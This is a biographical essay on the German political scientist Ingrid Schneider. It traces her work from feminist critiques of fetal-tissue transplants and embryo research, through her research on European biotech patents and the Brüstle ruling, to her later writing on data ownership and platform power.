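# Ingrid Schneider: a political scientist's career from biomedicine policy to data and AI governance

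## From political science to biomedicine policy, 1987 to 2009

Ingrid Schneider (born 1962) is a German political scientist and a professor at the University of Hamburg, where she works on the ethics and governance of information technology. She previously spent more than two decades studying what medicine and industry may do with human tissue, eggs, embryos and genes. When she turned to data and AI, she again asked about ownership, consent and public control.

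Most of Schneider's early work belongs to biopolitics. In German political science, the word often means the politics of the human body, reproduction and the life sciences. That sense fits her work better than the philosopher Michel Foucault's, which refers to the way modern states manage the life and health of their populations. Her other field is technology assessment, which studies the social, legal and ethical effects of a technology in order to advise policymakers. The Bundestag, the German parliament, has its own office for such studies.

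Schneider completed her habilitation in January 2010 with a study of European patents. In Germany, scholars need this qualification, which many other countries lack, to teach a subject independently. They earn it after the doctorate, usually by writing a second major thesis.

### From Latin America to the clinic

Schneider received her diploma in political science, roughly a master's degree, in 1987. Her earliest publications listed in the University of Hamburg's *Schriftenverzeichnis* are about Latin America. They are articles from 1987 and 1988 on poverty and repression in Colombia and on the region's domestic servants, including their attempts to form unions. In 1989 a Hamburg institute for Latin American research published her 120-page study of the social effects of economic crisis and structural adjustment, the spending cuts and market reforms that international lenders demanded from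 indebted countries. The same year she co-edited a book on women in the world economy. She also worked in the Senate Chancellery, the central office of Hamburg's state government, and as a fact-checker at the news magazine *Stern*, according to her University of Hamburg staff page, *Prof. Dr. Ingrid Schneider*.

Population policy seems to have led her to medicine. In 1991 she wrote in a development-policy journal about vaccines against pregnancy. In 1994 she covered the preparations for the United Nations population conference in Cairo and accused the Vatican of blocking progress on women's rights. Both articles concern what governments and researchers do about women's fertility. Her doctoral thesis addressed a related concern in hospitals. Rainer Tetzlaff, a Hamburg political scientist known for his work on Africa and development, supervised the thesis, according to RelBib's library record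 *Schneider, Ingrid 1962-*.

The publisher Campus released the thesis in 1995 as *Föten*, whose full title means "Fetuses: the new medical raw material". Schneider's CV dates the doctorate to 1996. German universities commonly confer the degree only after the thesis is in print, which would explain why the book came out first.

### Fetal tissue and the Hanover symposium

Parkinson's disease destroys nerve cells deep in the brain that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger the body needs for controlled movement. Drugs can make up for some of the missing dopamine, but they do not stop the loss of cells. From the late 1980s, surgeons in several countries tried to replace the cells. They took tissue from the brains of aborted fetuses, at the stage when dopamine cells are forming, and injected it into patients' brains. They hoped the cells would survive, connect with neighbouring cells and produce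 dopamine. One fetus yields few suitable cells, and most of those die during or soon after the transfer, so each patient needed tissue from several fetuses. The tissue also had to be fresh, which in practice meant several abortions on the same day.

In late January 1995, researchers from Hanover and Munich, who wanted to start such work in Germany, held a symposium at Hanover Medical School. *Föten als Heilmittel?* (1995), a newsletter article by BUKO Pharma-Kampagne, describes the event. BUKO campaigned on the conduct of drug companies in poor countries, and its account is openly hostile. The article also relies on information from Schneider and a fellow activist, Erika Feyerabend, so it is a better guide to their reasoning than to the researchers'.

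The organisers invited ethicists, moral theologians and a few journalists, but withdrew one journalist's invitation because they did not find her articles objective. After they also turned away reporters from large newspapers, the school's press officer arranged a press conference. Four drug companies sponsored the meeting. The researchers planned to transplant human fetal tissue into rats first and to treat patients later. By BUKO's count, surgeons around the world had already performed about 200 such transplants on people.

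Gerhard Walter, the group's spokesman, promised relief of symptoms but no cure. Doctors would ask each woman for her informed consent. On whether foreign brain tissue could change the recipient's personality, Walter reported a consensus among the participants that the cells carry a basic genetic programme but none of the "software" that makes up a person. Johannes Gründel, a Catholic moral theologian from Munich, found the use of fetal cells justifiable as long as it had no bearing on the abortion. If the abortion happens anyway, using the tissue harms nobody further and may help someone who is very ill. Walter also put the burden of proof on the critics, saying that society had to explain why the researchers should not go ahead.

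Schneider and Feyerabend disputed the premise that collecting fetal tissue leaves the abortion unchanged. In a joint press release with BUKO, they protested against the redefinition of women as suppliers of raw material. BUKO noted that the symposium's programme did not contain the word "woman". As BUKO Pharma-Kampagne set out the argument, a clinic that needs several usable fetuses on one day has reason to coordinate the abortions, to examine the women beforehand to check that the tissue is suitable, and to change the method of abortion so that the tissue comes out undamaged. The woman's treatment then follows somebody else's needs. Her consent is also less free than it looks, according to the argument, because saying no means refusing help to a sick person.

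Opponents of abortion also rejected the transplants, but Schneider's objection concerns what happens to the pregnant woman and does not depend on the moral status of the fetus. Parts of the case were speculative, such as BUKO's predictions that companies would buy and resell fetuses and that abortion law might become more liberal for women who released the tissue. The point about timing and examinations was much better supported, since it followed from the number of fetuses each patient required.

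The treatment never became routine. BUKO described the early results as meagre, reporting that some patients had died from the operation, some had not changed, and some could move slightly better. Two American trials, published in 2001 and 2003, compared the transplant with sham surgery. Both missed their main goals, and some patients developed involuntary movements. Researchers have since turned largely to dopamine cells grown from stem cells, which removes the need for several abortions per patient. When the stem cells come from embryos, however, their use raises the dispute that Schneider worked on next.

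### FINRRAGE, ReproKult and the archive

Schneider signed the 1995 press release as a member of FINRRAGE, the Feminist International Network of Resistance to Reproductive Technologies and Genetic Engineering. She was active there for many years, and also in ReproKult, a German network with similar concerns. In 2017 she gave the papers she had collected for research, teaching and campaigning to Hamburg's central library for women's, gender and queer studies. The collection is called "Archive on population policies on women's bodies". Filter and Reich, who edited its catalogue in 2018, say it focuses on the debates from the 1980s to the early 2000s. The folders cover in vitro fertilisation (IVF), prenatal testing and abortion, the organ trade, and birth control in what was then called the Third World. They contain activist appeals, newspaper cuttings, scientific papers and one working paper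 from the Bundestag commission on which Schneider sat.

In her 2003 essay *Dialektik der prokreativen Aufklärung* ("Dialectic of procreative enlightenment"), Schneider distinguishes two waves of feminist criticism of reproductive technology. In the 1980s, feminists attacked the technology as an attempt by men to control women's capacity to give birth. In the 1990s, they grew wary of casting women as victims and looked at how IVF changes the way women see themselves, and at the new responsibility it places on them for having a healthy child. Schneider herself argues against liberal accounts that consider only individual choice. She holds that technology that promises control over reproduction also produces new kinds of insecurity.

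She supports this partly with numbers. In Germany in 1999, just under 15 percent of IVF treatments led to a birth. In a study from Münster, childless couples attended seven counselling sessions over six months, and the researchers credited the counselling with a pregnancy rate of 15.8 percent. IVF at the city's university hospital achieved 14.6 percent over the same period, with an average of two treatment cycles. Couples who choose counselling may differ from couples who choose IVF, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it makes it fair for her to ask why the other ways of dealing with childlessness had become marginal.

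### The study commission on medicine

The Bundestag set up the study commission "Law and Ethics of Modern Medicine" on 24 March 2000 with the consent of all parliamentary groups. A study commission brings members of parliament and outside experts together on equal terms for a limited time. This one had to describe the state of medical research, find gaps in the law and propose limits that respect human dignity. Schneider joined in October 2000. The commission's report on stem cells, *Zweiter Zwischenbericht der Enquete-Kommission Recht und Ethik der modernen Medizin* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2001), lists her among the Social Democrats' experts.

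Embryonic stem cells can multiply almost without limit and develop into many kinds of tissue. Researchers obtain them by destroying an embryo about four days old, a ball of 100 to 200 cells. Germany's Embryo Protection Act forbade this but did not forbid importing stem cells already extracted abroad, because such cells can no longer grow into a human being and so do not count as embryos. According to the Nationaler Ethikrat (2007), the government's ethics council, the German Research Foundation came out in favour of research on imported cells in May 2001. It wanted scientists in Germany to be free to extract cells themselves at a later stage. Schneider and the Hamburg biologist Regine Kollek responded in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* on 5 July under the headline "Concealed interests".

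The commission's members disagreed mainly about the embryo's moral status. Some held that an embryo has full human dignity from the moment of fertilisation, so nobody may weigh its life against research goals. Others thought that its claim to protection grows as it develops, which leaves some room for weighing. The short version of the report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Forschung an importierten humanen embryonalen Stammzellen* (2001), shows that they still agreed on much. The commission declined to recommend extracting stem cells even from "surplus" embryos left over from IVF. All members rejected imports of cells from embryos that laboratories had cloned or made for research.

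The remaining dispute concerned existing cell lines from surplus embryos. Supporters of importing them could point out that the embryo was dead before import, and that the German constitution guarantees freedom of research without an express limit. Opponents replied that using the cells condones the way others obtained them, and that German demand might lead to the destruction of more embryos. Even some who condemned the extraction could accept imports under narrow conditions as the lesser evil if a complete ban was unattainable. The commission adopted the full report on 12 November 2001 with one vote against and three abstentions. Because the report sets out the rival positions side by side, the vote shows agreement on the presentation but is little guide to members' views on imports.

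In her writing from these years, Schneider criticizes embryonic stem cell research for reasons close to those of 1995. She focuses on how the research affects fertility treatment and leaves the argument about moral status to others. She argues that once laboratories want embryos, clinics have an incentive to produce more than their patients need. In her account, IVF then becomes a procurement agency for science, with doctors as brokers and couples as suppliers of raw material. The British philosopher John Harris had defended the research on the ground that it avoids wasting surplus embryos, which exist anyway. Schneider's point about incentives is a reply to this argument, since demand can increase the surplus.

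She was just as critical of preimplantation diagnosis, the genetic testing of embryos before a pregnancy begins. The clinic creates eight to ten embryos, removes one or two cells from each on the third day, and transfers only those without the trait. Schneider objected that this reduces the embryo to genetic information, and she expected better technology to widen the list of traits tested for. Supporters were thinking of couples who carry a serious hereditary disease, whose alternative was often a pregnancy followed by a prenatal test and perhaps an abortion. They saw a contradiction in a law that permitted the abortion but not the earlier test. Schneider's prediction does not address that argument, which concerns couples with one known disease in the family.

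Schneider gave evidence on the stem cell bill on 11 March 2002, according to the University of Hamburg's list of her advisory work, *Gutachtertätigkeit bzw. Teilnahme an wiss. Beratergremien in den letzten 5 Jahren*. The resulting act was a compromise between the camps. It banned the import and use of embryonic stem cells in principle but permitted exceptions for important research on cell lines from before 1 January 2002. The cut-off date partly addressed the worry about demand, because German orders could not then cause the destruction of more embryos. In 2008 parliament moved the date to May 2007, which weakened that assurance. Schneider's side lost on embryo testing, which the Bundestag allowed in 2011 for couples at high risk of passing on a serious hereditary disease.

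Schneider did not think a strict law was enough. She pointed out that the Embryo Protection Act had not led to a single prosecution and that violations could hardly come to light without effective official oversight of the IVF clinics. Britain permitted more, but it had an authority that licensed clinics, kept a register and checked quality.

### BIOGUM: gift, sale and inalienability

From 2002 to 2016 Schneider worked at BIOGUM, the University of Hamburg's research centre for biotechnology, society and the environment. There she took up the general problem behind fetal tissue and embryos, which is what rules should govern the transfer of a part of one person's body to another person, a clinic or a laboratory. A 2003 chapter on eggs and sperm places the possible rules between gift, sale and inalienability, and a 2006 article offers a classification for body substances in general.

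A gift rule lets people give the substance away but not take money for it, while a sale rule lets them name a price. If the substance is inalienable, people may neither give it away nor sell it, because lawmakers think any transfer does harm.

These categories quickly blur in egg donation. A donor takes a course of hormones and undergoes a minor operation, both of which carry risks. German law treats eggs as inalienable in that doctors may not use one woman's eggs to give another woman a child. Many countries that allow the procedure call it a gift. But few women go through it for a stranger without some return, so clinics pay a lump sum for "expenses", or charge a woman less for her own fertility treatment if she gives up some of her eggs. The donation is still legally a gift, but to a woman short of money these returns amount to a price. Schneider calls this "indirect commodification" in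 the title of a 2009 chapter.

Cloning research uses large numbers of eggs, so it added a second group of buyers. In 2006 Schneider warned of the "perils of commodification" in both fields and called for European and international regulation, and in June 2007 she made the case to a bioethics group in the European Parliament. A national ban is hard to enforce against patients who can travel. Defenders of payment see this as a reason to oppose prohibition, which they say drives the trade to places with less protection. They also argue that a woman who bears pain and risk has at least as good a claim to money as the clinic that treats her.

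The stakes are higher with kidneys because patients die waiting for them. Full inalienability would end living donation, so the choice is between gift and sale. Advocates of a regulated market expect payment to increase the supply of organs, while critics ask who would sell them. In 1995 BUKO Pharma-Kampagne cited an estimate that living people supplied 80 percent of the kidneys transplanted in Brazil, compared with 10 percent in Europe. It also described wealthy Europeans who flew to Brazil or India for an organ while the donor received a few marks. Schneider spoke as an expert at a Bundestag session on regulated organ trade in October 2004. In 2007 she published an article that presents the non-commercial transfer of organs as a requirement of "global public policy".

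A rule that tissue must be donated as a gift has a weakness, because a company may profit from what it develops with tissue the donor gave for free. In a 2004 paper for the German Medical Association, Schneider therefore discussed unpaid donation together with benefit sharing, the idea that part of the gains should go back to donors or to the public.

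## European patents and who should control them, 1999 to 2019

Companies that develop products from donated tissue usually try to patent those products. A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for up to 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. It does not give the holder permission to use the invention, which other laws may still forbid. Inventors who want protection in several European countries can apply to the European Patent Office (EPO) in Munich. European states founded the EPO by treaty in the 1970s, outside the institutions of what is now the European Union, and its members include countries that have never joined the EU, such as Switzerland. The European Parliament has no authority over it, and judgments of the EU's Court of Justice do not bind it, although its boards of appeal find them persuasive.

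Few people besides lawyers, engineers and scientists were involved in European patents until the European Commission proposed a directive on biotechnology patents in October 1988. Campaigners objected to "patents on life", and some feared that broad patents on genes would block research. Supporters argued that nobody would invest in new drugs without patent protection. *Menschenwuerde und Biopatentierung im Europarecht*, a paper on the dispute from the Free University of Berlin, cites development costs of up to several hundred million marks for a single medicine. In March 1995 the European Parliament rejected the directive, even though its negotiators had agreed the text with the governments. The Commission proposed a new version that December, and Parliament accepted it in 1998 as Directive 98/44/EC.

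The directive allows patents on genes isolated from the body, even if they are identical to the natural ones. Article 5 rules out patents on the human body at any stage of its development. The "ordre public" clause in Article 6 bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend against public order or morality. Its examples include human cloning, changes to the human germ line (the genes that pass to later generations) and "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes". The Netherlands asked the Court of Justice to annul the directive, partly on grounds of human dignity. The Court refused, and the EPO's journal reprinted the judgment as *Urteil des Gerichtshofes der Europäischen Gemeinschaft vom 9. Oktober 2001* (2002). By then the EPO's governing council had copied the directive's main provisions into its own rules, so limits that the European Parliament had fought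 for also applied at the EPO, which the Parliament does not control.

### How patent law became political

Schneider's habilitation thesis, *Das Europäische Patentsystem* (2010), is 771 pages long and follows the directive from its first draft to its effects in national law. She asks how a field that even most lawyers found inaccessible came to occupy parliaments for two decades, and whether the dispute changed how Europe makes patent rules. She concentrates on medicine and leaves out plants and animals.

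The theory comes from research on governance, meaning how governments make and enforce rules together with agencies, courts, companies and civil society. Researchers had studied governments, companies and campaign groups closely but had paid little attention to parliaments. Schneider wants to bring "parliaments back in". In *Das Europäische Patentsystem* she argues that parliaments lose further standing when nobody analyses what they do.

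Schneider uses the sluice model of the sociologist Bernhard Peters and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to explain how public concerns reach lawmakers. They divide politics into a centre, made up of parliament, government, courts and administration, and a periphery of associations, campaigners and the wider public. The centre handles most business by routine. When a problem becomes controversial, people in the periphery can push it onto the agenda, but their concerns can lead to binding decisions only after passing through elections, parliamentary debates or court proceedings, which are the sluices. Under this model, a decision on an important question lacks democratic legitimacy if officials make it among themselves, however competent they are. Schneider thinks this had happened in biotechnology before the directive, because patent offices and courts had moved the line between discovery and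 invention case by case, and judges had become substitute legislators.

Schneider uses frame analysis, a method she takes from the policy researchers Donald Schön and Martin Rein. A frame is a set of assumptions about what the problem is. People with different frames can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact, so further facts rarely settle their dispute. From interviews, parliamentary hearings and documents, Schneider reconstructs two main frames, one about the economy and one about ethics. Until 1995 the two frames were simply opposed. After the veto, both sides scaled down their demands. Supporters of patents gave up protection for gene fragments of unknown function, and critics concentrated on the human body and reproductive genetics.

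While Germany was turning the directive into national law, the two sides there began to borrow each other's arguments, with supporters making ethical points and critics making economic ones. The main issue was absolute product protection, under which a patent on a gene covers every use of it. Someone who finds a gene's role in one disease could then demand payment from whoever discovers its role in another. Critics called this an excessive reward. In December 2004 the Bundestag limited the protection, so that a patent on a human gene sequence covers only the use named in the claim.

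Schneider concludes that parliaments and civil society brought new social, ethical and economic views into patent policy and helped to democratise it. The 1995 veto and the German gene rule are good evidence for this, because in both cases elected members changed the law against resistance from the executive. It is harder to tell how much the shift in frames contributed. The Court of Justice ruled against Germany on 28 October 2004 for missing the deadline, and the governing parties reached their compromise with the justice ministry on 11 November. Legal pressure explains this timing at least as well as the new frames do. Schneider also took part in the events she describes. She sat on the Bundestag's study commission when it gave its opinion on the German bill in January 2001, so she had good access but was less detached.

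The constitutional lawyer Ulrich Karpen reviewed the book in *Governance in der EU* (2013), whose full title translates as "Governance in the EU: empirically rich, linguistically poor, theoretically overloaded". He recommends the empirical part as dense and full of facts, and finds the chapters on patent law important and readable. But he thinks the theory contributes little. He writes that it is hardly news in a democracy that legitimacy comes from elections and parliaments, and asks what the elaborate frame analysis adds to the finding that both sides moved towards a compromise. He also lists pages of jargon and grammatical slips.

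Some of Karpen's complaints are matters of taste, such as his dislike of the term "civil society". He also singles out a phrase about the "reactive and anticipatory temporality" of legislation, but the book's next sentence explains that laws deal with problems from the past and bind people in the future. His remark about legitimacy overlooks that Schneider was criticizing a branch of research that had stopped paying attention to parliaments. His criticism of the frame analysis is stronger. The analysis describes well how the arguments changed, but a reader could learn most of what happened from the legislative history alone. Hanns Ullrich, a scholar of patent and competition law, also reviewed the book, and another review appeared in the EPO's magazine, *Gazette*.

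### The EPO and its experts

In her English-language article *Governing the patent system in Europe* (2009), Schneider argues that the European Patent Office (EPO) makes policy tacitly. When a new technology appears, the EPO's examiners and appeal boards have to decide how older legal terms apply to it. Each decision looks technical, but together they determine what companies can own. The officials who make these decisions answer to no parliament, and Schneider finds deficits in both legitimacy and accountability. She proposes that the EU and the EPO develop their rules together in a more accountable way. Her book similarly recommends changing the EPO's structure and involving a wider circle of experts. She also calls for a "patent impact assessment", a form of technology assessment for patent law.

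The European Patent Office invited Schneider to a workshop on its relations with civil society in January 2009 and appointed her to its standing advisory committee for 2009 to 2012, according to the University of Hamburg.

In a chapter of *Methodenfragen des Patentrechts* (2018), edited by Axel Metzger, Schneider explains why outsiders nevertheless have little influence. The chapter expands part of her thesis and relies on the political scientist Peter Haas's concept of an epistemic community, a network of experts with a recognised claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging knowledge, and a practical task. In patent law they include examiners, patent attorneys, judges, professors and ministry officials. Many have trained in both science and law, and prospective European patent attorneys sit an examination run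 by the EPO.

Schneider attributes four core beliefs to this community:

- Patent law is neutral and does not judge whether a technology is desirable.
- It promotes innovation, and regulating technology is a job for other laws.
- The same rules should apply to every industry and region.
- More and stronger patents bring more innovation.

She considers these beliefs axioms, because the community seldom tests them. The belief about innovation is also hard to test, since studies often use the number of patents to measure innovation, which makes the argument circular. Lawyers have more power than most experts because they also draft the statutes and examination guidelines, decide the cases and publish the commentaries on them. But in her chapter in Metzger's volume, Schneider disputes the claim that the patent system is wholly closed to outsiders and finds signs of both opening and renewed closure.

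The patent profession has a serious case for keeping control of these decisions. An applicant whose invention meets the legal conditions is entitled to a patent, and an official who could refuse it for political reasons would be exercising arbitrary power. Examiners know chemistry and law but have no mandate to judge morals. The patent specialist Crespi, whom Schneider quotes, called the grant of a patent "an event from which nothing follows consequentially and inevitably". Refusing a patent does not stop anyone from using the technology, and may make it cheaper to use, but parliaments that object to a technology can prohibit it.

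Schneider replies that patents attract money, so granting or refusing them influences which technologies companies develop. Refusing a patent is a mild measure because it removes an incentive but leaves research free. The argument for neutrality also became harder to sustain in Europe after 1998. Once the ordre public clause was law, someone had to decide what counts as a use of an embryo, which is a moral choice whether the term is read narrowly or broadly.

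### Brüstle v Greenpeace

Schneider had argued for a broad reading of the exclusion of embryos since the first disputes over it. In July 2002 she gave evidence as an expert at the EPO's hearing on the "Edinburgh patent", which the office admitted it had granted by mistake. The patent's 14 opponents included Greenpeace and the governments of Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. In 2006 she sent a brief to the EPO's highest board in a case about stem cells from the University of Wisconsin. The EPO interpreted the exclusion broadly in both cases.

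Meanwhile, another dispute had begun in the German courts. Oliver Brüstle, a neuroscientist at the University of Bonn, applied for a German patent in 1997 and received it in 1999. D Young & Co's *CJEU Stem Cell Patents* explains that the patent concerned a method for turning embryonic stem cells into nerve cells. Doctors hoped to transplant such cells, in place of fetal tissue, into patients with diseases such as Parkinson's.

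Greenpeace asked the Federal Patent Court to annul the patent, and in December 2006 the court annulled part of it. The university complained in a press release, *Bundespatentgericht verbietet, was Stammzellgesetz erlaubt* (2006), that the court was forbidding what Germany's Stem Cell Act allowed. Brüstle appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which referred three questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice: whether "human embryo" includes every stage from fertilisation, whether scientific research is an industrial or commercial use, and whether the exclusion applies if the patent claims only the cells but obtaining them required destroying an embryo.

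On 18 October 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a human egg counts as an embryo from fertilisation. So does an unfertilised egg that scientists have made to divide, if it can begin developing into a human being. The exclusion from patenting also covers research when it is the subject of a patent application, because a patent is by nature commercial. The last and most consequential answer was that an invention is unpatentable if it requires "the prior destruction of human embryos or their use as base material", however long ago that happened and even if the application does not mention embryos. The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar question, according to the Court's press release.

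While the case was pending, Schneider and a co-author, D. Jones, published a letter in *Nature*, "More at stake in stem cell patents". That spring, a group of leading stem cell researchers had warned in the same journal that companies would not develop treatments in Europe without patents. Schneider replies in full in *Das EuGH-Urteil »Brüstle versus Greenpeace«* (2011), a 36-page article on the judgment. She considers the broad reading right because it matches the directive's wording and history, and earlier decisions by the EPO and the Federal Patent Court. She also thinks it benefits science, because publicly funded researchers can work freely when nobody owns the basic methods.

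On investment, Schneider points to the United States, where patents on embryonic stem cells were available. The company Geron held the most important ones and had started the world's first clinical trial of a treatment made from these cells, but it stopped the trial in 2011 and abandoned the field. This shows that patents are not enough to make a treatment succeed, but it doesn't answer the researchers' concern that companies would not invest without them. Other companies have continued to test treatments made from embryonic stem cells.

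In a legal critique, *Brüstle gegen Greenpeace*, Molnár-Gábor (2012) questions parts of the Court's reasoning and criticises it for imposing one answer on an ethical question that the member states answer differently. Schneider welcomes the harmonisation, though she too sees democratic deficits in the case. ALLEA, the federation of European academies, argues in its *New statement on the patentability of inventions involving human embryonic stem cells in Europe* that the same moral standards should apply to research and to patents. If a country permits and funds the research, it seems odd to call the resulting invention immoral. A state can consistently tolerate an activity without rewarding it, but the objection has force where the state already funds the work.

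The ruling had less effect than either side expected. On 27 November 2012 the German Federal Court of Justice let Brüstle keep the patent in a narrower form, which excludes only cells obtained by destroying embryos. Managing IP's *Good news for stem cell patents in German Brüstle ruling* reflects how patent lawyers saw the outcome. In 2014 the EU court also narrowed its definition of an embryo, excluding unfertilised eggs that have begun to divide but lack the inherent capacity to develop into a human being.

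### The Commission's expert group

The European Commission set up a group of 15 experts in November 2012 to advise it on the directive. The group met 18 times in Brussels, starting in December 2013. Its members came from universities, industry, the EPO and interest groups. At least five worked in patent practice, including all three who drafted parts of the report. Schneider was the only political scientist. Ethical questions were outside the group's mandate because the Commission has a separate body for them.

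According to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Expert Group* (2016), the members could not agree on plants, stem cells or patents on DNA, the three topics they discussed. A large majority advised against reopening the directive, comparing it to opening "Pandora's Box". Schneider dissented from the majority on stem cells. On DNA, the group was divided over absolute product protection, which Germany had restricted in 2004, and she filed a second dissent.

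The vote on stem cells was 13 to 2. The majority understood the Brüstle ruling as a ban on patents that depend on destroying embryos, and recommended no further action on the word "use". They thought a ban covering every use would go too far, because it would exclude all inventions based on cells from embryos. Schneider and Christoph Then, of the campaign No Patents on Seeds!, wanted the Commission to state that any use of an embryo rules out a patent unless the use benefits that embryo. If the Commission would not, they wanted legislation.

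In *Dissenting Opinion on Stem Cell Report*, Schneider argues from the wording of the directive, which refers to "uses" without distinguishing destructive from harmless ones. She adds that Parliament had originally proposed to exclude all "methods in which human embryos are used", and that the Court mentioned use as base material alongside destruction. Her argument about the wording is strong, and the EPO itself refuses patents on methods that use an embryo directly without destroying it. However, the Court had only been asked about destruction, so its judgment does not settle whether non-destructive uses are excluded.

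The dispute had practical consequences because patent offices judge an invention by what was possible on the day the application was filed. In January 2008 a team led by Young Chung reported that it had grown a stem cell line from a single cell taken from an eight-cell embryo, without destroying the embryo. The EPO reasoned that from then on anyone could in principle obtain such cells without destroying an embryo, so it accepted applications filed after that date. In October 2015 it moved the date back to June 2003, when a patent application had described how to obtain stem cells from unfertilised eggs.

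Schneider calls this use of the 2008 method a "legal artefact". It rested on one cell line, which other researchers could not obtain. The team had frozen the embryos and never transferred them to a womb, and the removed cell might itself have been able to develop into a human being. She rejects the 2003 date because stem cells from unfertilised eggs lack a father's genes and so are not the same as embryonic stem cells. Her strongest objection is her doubt about whether the methods work as described. It matters less that few laboratories adopted them, because the test in patent law is whether a method was available, not how widely it was used.

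She also complains that the EPO announced the 2008 date at conferences for patent lawyers but not in its published guidelines, and that it would not tell the group how many applications were pending. By one count she cites, the office had granted 157 patents involving human embryonic stem cells by 2014, but another count, done by hand, found 68 by 2015. The difference supports her demand that the EPO publish its own figures and state openly when its practice changes.

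### Genome editing and the limits of the clause

In the book chapter *Patent Governance, Ethics and Democracy* (2019), Schneider extends these complaints to genome editing with CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place and changing it. In an egg, a sperm cell or an early embryo, the change can pass to all later generations. The European Parliament had excluded patents on such changes in 1998, when nobody could yet make them reliably. Schneider believes the ordre public clause was meant to be used this way, to assess a technology before companies have invested in it.

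In the 2019 chapter she argues that the EPO has circumvented some of the clause's limits through its granting practice and case law. She wants the office and the Commission to interpret the directive in light of its history and purpose, and to account publicly for how they apply it. In her dissent she had already asked both to confirm that the exclusions cover CRISPR in human embryos and germ cells. Such a statement would prevent patents on editing embryos, but it would have little effect on patents for the CRISPR tool itself, because most of its uses, in plants, animals and adult patients, do not involve human embryos.

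## The move to informatics and the question of who controls data, 2015 to 2024

Schneider's 2019 chapter on patents and genome editing has the same title as a talk she gave in Cambridge in early September 2015. Earlier that week, she chaired a session on big data, data ownership and privacy in Glasgow, at the annual conference of EPIP, an association for research on intellectual property policy. Big data means collections so large and varied that people need software to find patterns in them. The subject was close to her years of work on who may own a gene sequence. A gene sequence and a customer's browsing history are both information, which any number of people can use without using it up, so lawmakers have to decide whether anyone may stop others from using it.

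Schneider worked on biomedicine and data at the same time for several years, according to the University of Hamburg's archived staff page. In September 2014 she and a colleague from Norway, Ann Rudinow Saetnan, convened a conference track called "Big Brother - Big Data", with 20 papers. Her listed talks on data begin in 2015. On 20 and 21 June 2016 she attended a workshop in Oxford on big data, ethics and the market. On 22 June she was in Berlin, where the German Ethics Council asked whether CRISPR would undermine moral standards. That year she also spoke about "the measured patient" and wearable health devices, topics that belong to both fields.

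From 2015 to 2018 Schneider was in the political science working group of ABIDA ("Assessing Big Data"), a project funded by the federal research ministry. Its task, according to ABIDA's *Datenplattformen und Datenhandel*, was to explore what society could gain or lose when organisations collect, link and analyse large amounts of data, and to draft options for policymakers. This was technology assessment, which Schneider had already done for other technologies. She and eight colleagues wrote an 82-page chapter, published in 2018, that surveys big data for political scientists.

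Her positions changed more slowly than her research. In 2014 she received the title of professor under section 17 of Hamburg's higher education law, which lets a university give the title to scholars whose work meets the standard for professors without appointing them to a professorship. She therefore remained a senior researcher at BIOGUM. In January 2017 she moved to the new Ethics in Information Technology group at the Department of Informatics. The philosopher Judith Simon has held the chair in ethics there since February 2017, as the university reported in *Chancen und Risiken von „Big Data“* (2017). Schneider was a senior researcher in the group until 2021 and has been a professor at the department since 2022, according to the University of Hamburg. Her title is Professor for Political Science.

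### Data-based capitalism and the state

Schneider edited *The Politics of Big Data* (2018) with Saetnan and Nicola Green. Her chapter, "Bringing the state back in", covers "Big Data-based capitalism, disruption, and novel regulatory approaches in Europe". Its title echoes that of a well-known 1985 book whose editors thought social scientists had neglected the state as a force of its own. Schneider had made the same complaint about parliaments in her habilitation thesis.

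She summarises her diagnosis in *Data value and just distribution of benefits and risks* (2021), a statement for the Indian organisation IT for Change. A platform offers its service for free, and each new user makes it more useful to the others. It records what users do and builds profiles of them, and advertisers pay to reach people with a particular profile. The more users a platform has, the harder it is for any of them to leave, so a single user has almost no bargaining power. Schneider considers this a political problem as well as an economic one, because a few companies decide who has access to information about nearly everyone.

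The EU was then using competition law and data protection law against this power. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google 2.4 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a legal ground such as consent for any use of personal data and covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU. Schneider later cites her 2018 chapter for the view that the EU will remain an important force in shaping the data economy. She argues that national governments have lost some of their ability to steer it because data cross borders easily. She also calls the state Janus-faced, since a government that can protect citizens from companies can also spy on them.

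Neither law changes users' bargaining position much. People who click "accept" on a consent banner still deal with the platform individually, on its terms.

### Four ways to control a glucose reading

Schneider gave her inaugural lecture, "Who owns the data?", at the Department of Informatics on 18 June 2018. Chancellor Angela Merkel had asked the same question in Davos that January and said that democracy and economic success in the digital age would depend on the answer. Schneider also spoke on the subject that year to audiences including the German chambers of commerce, the finance ministry and, in August, political scientists at the conference announced in *Political economy and governance of the ownership of data* (2018).

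Schneider made her argument in full in a 2019 book chapter on control of data "between market, state, community and trust". That June she published a shorter essay in *APuZ 24–26/2019*, an issue on the data economy from the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). In the essay, she takes one model from each of four thinkers and asks whether it preserves people's control over information about themselves and allows both commercial use and use for the common good.

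A glucose app, which is not Schneider's example, illustrates the differences. A woman with diabetes wears a sensor that sends a reading to her phone every five minutes. The app company stores the readings, along with records of her meals and insulin doses. Researchers, a drug company and an insurer all want this data. At present the company largely decides who gets which data, within the limits of data protection law and the terms she accepted when she installed the app.

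The computer scientist Jaron Lanier would let the patient sell her readings. He notes that online translation services learn from the work of human translators, who get nothing for it, and he wants a tiny payment to go to the person who supplied a piece of data each time someone uses it. The patient would set her own price, and the state would punish cheating. Schneider likes the recognition this gives to people who supply data but rejects the rest of the proposal. Opening a single website can set off 50 to 100 connections to other companies, and nobody can negotiate with them all. The value also comes from combining and analysing many people's data, so one patient's readings would earn her very little. If she was short of money, she might sell them to the insurer anyway and later pay a higher premium. Paying everyone correctly would also require recording every use of every reading, which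 Schneider compares to Orwell.

She supports the point about money with a newspaper's calculation that Facebook's revenue is only eight euros per user per year. That figure looks too low, since Wolfie Christl, writing in the same bpb issue, puts Facebook's 2018 advertising revenue at 55 billion dollars, or about 24 dollars for each of its roughly 2.3 billion users. Still, 24 dollars a year before costs would not give a user much market power.

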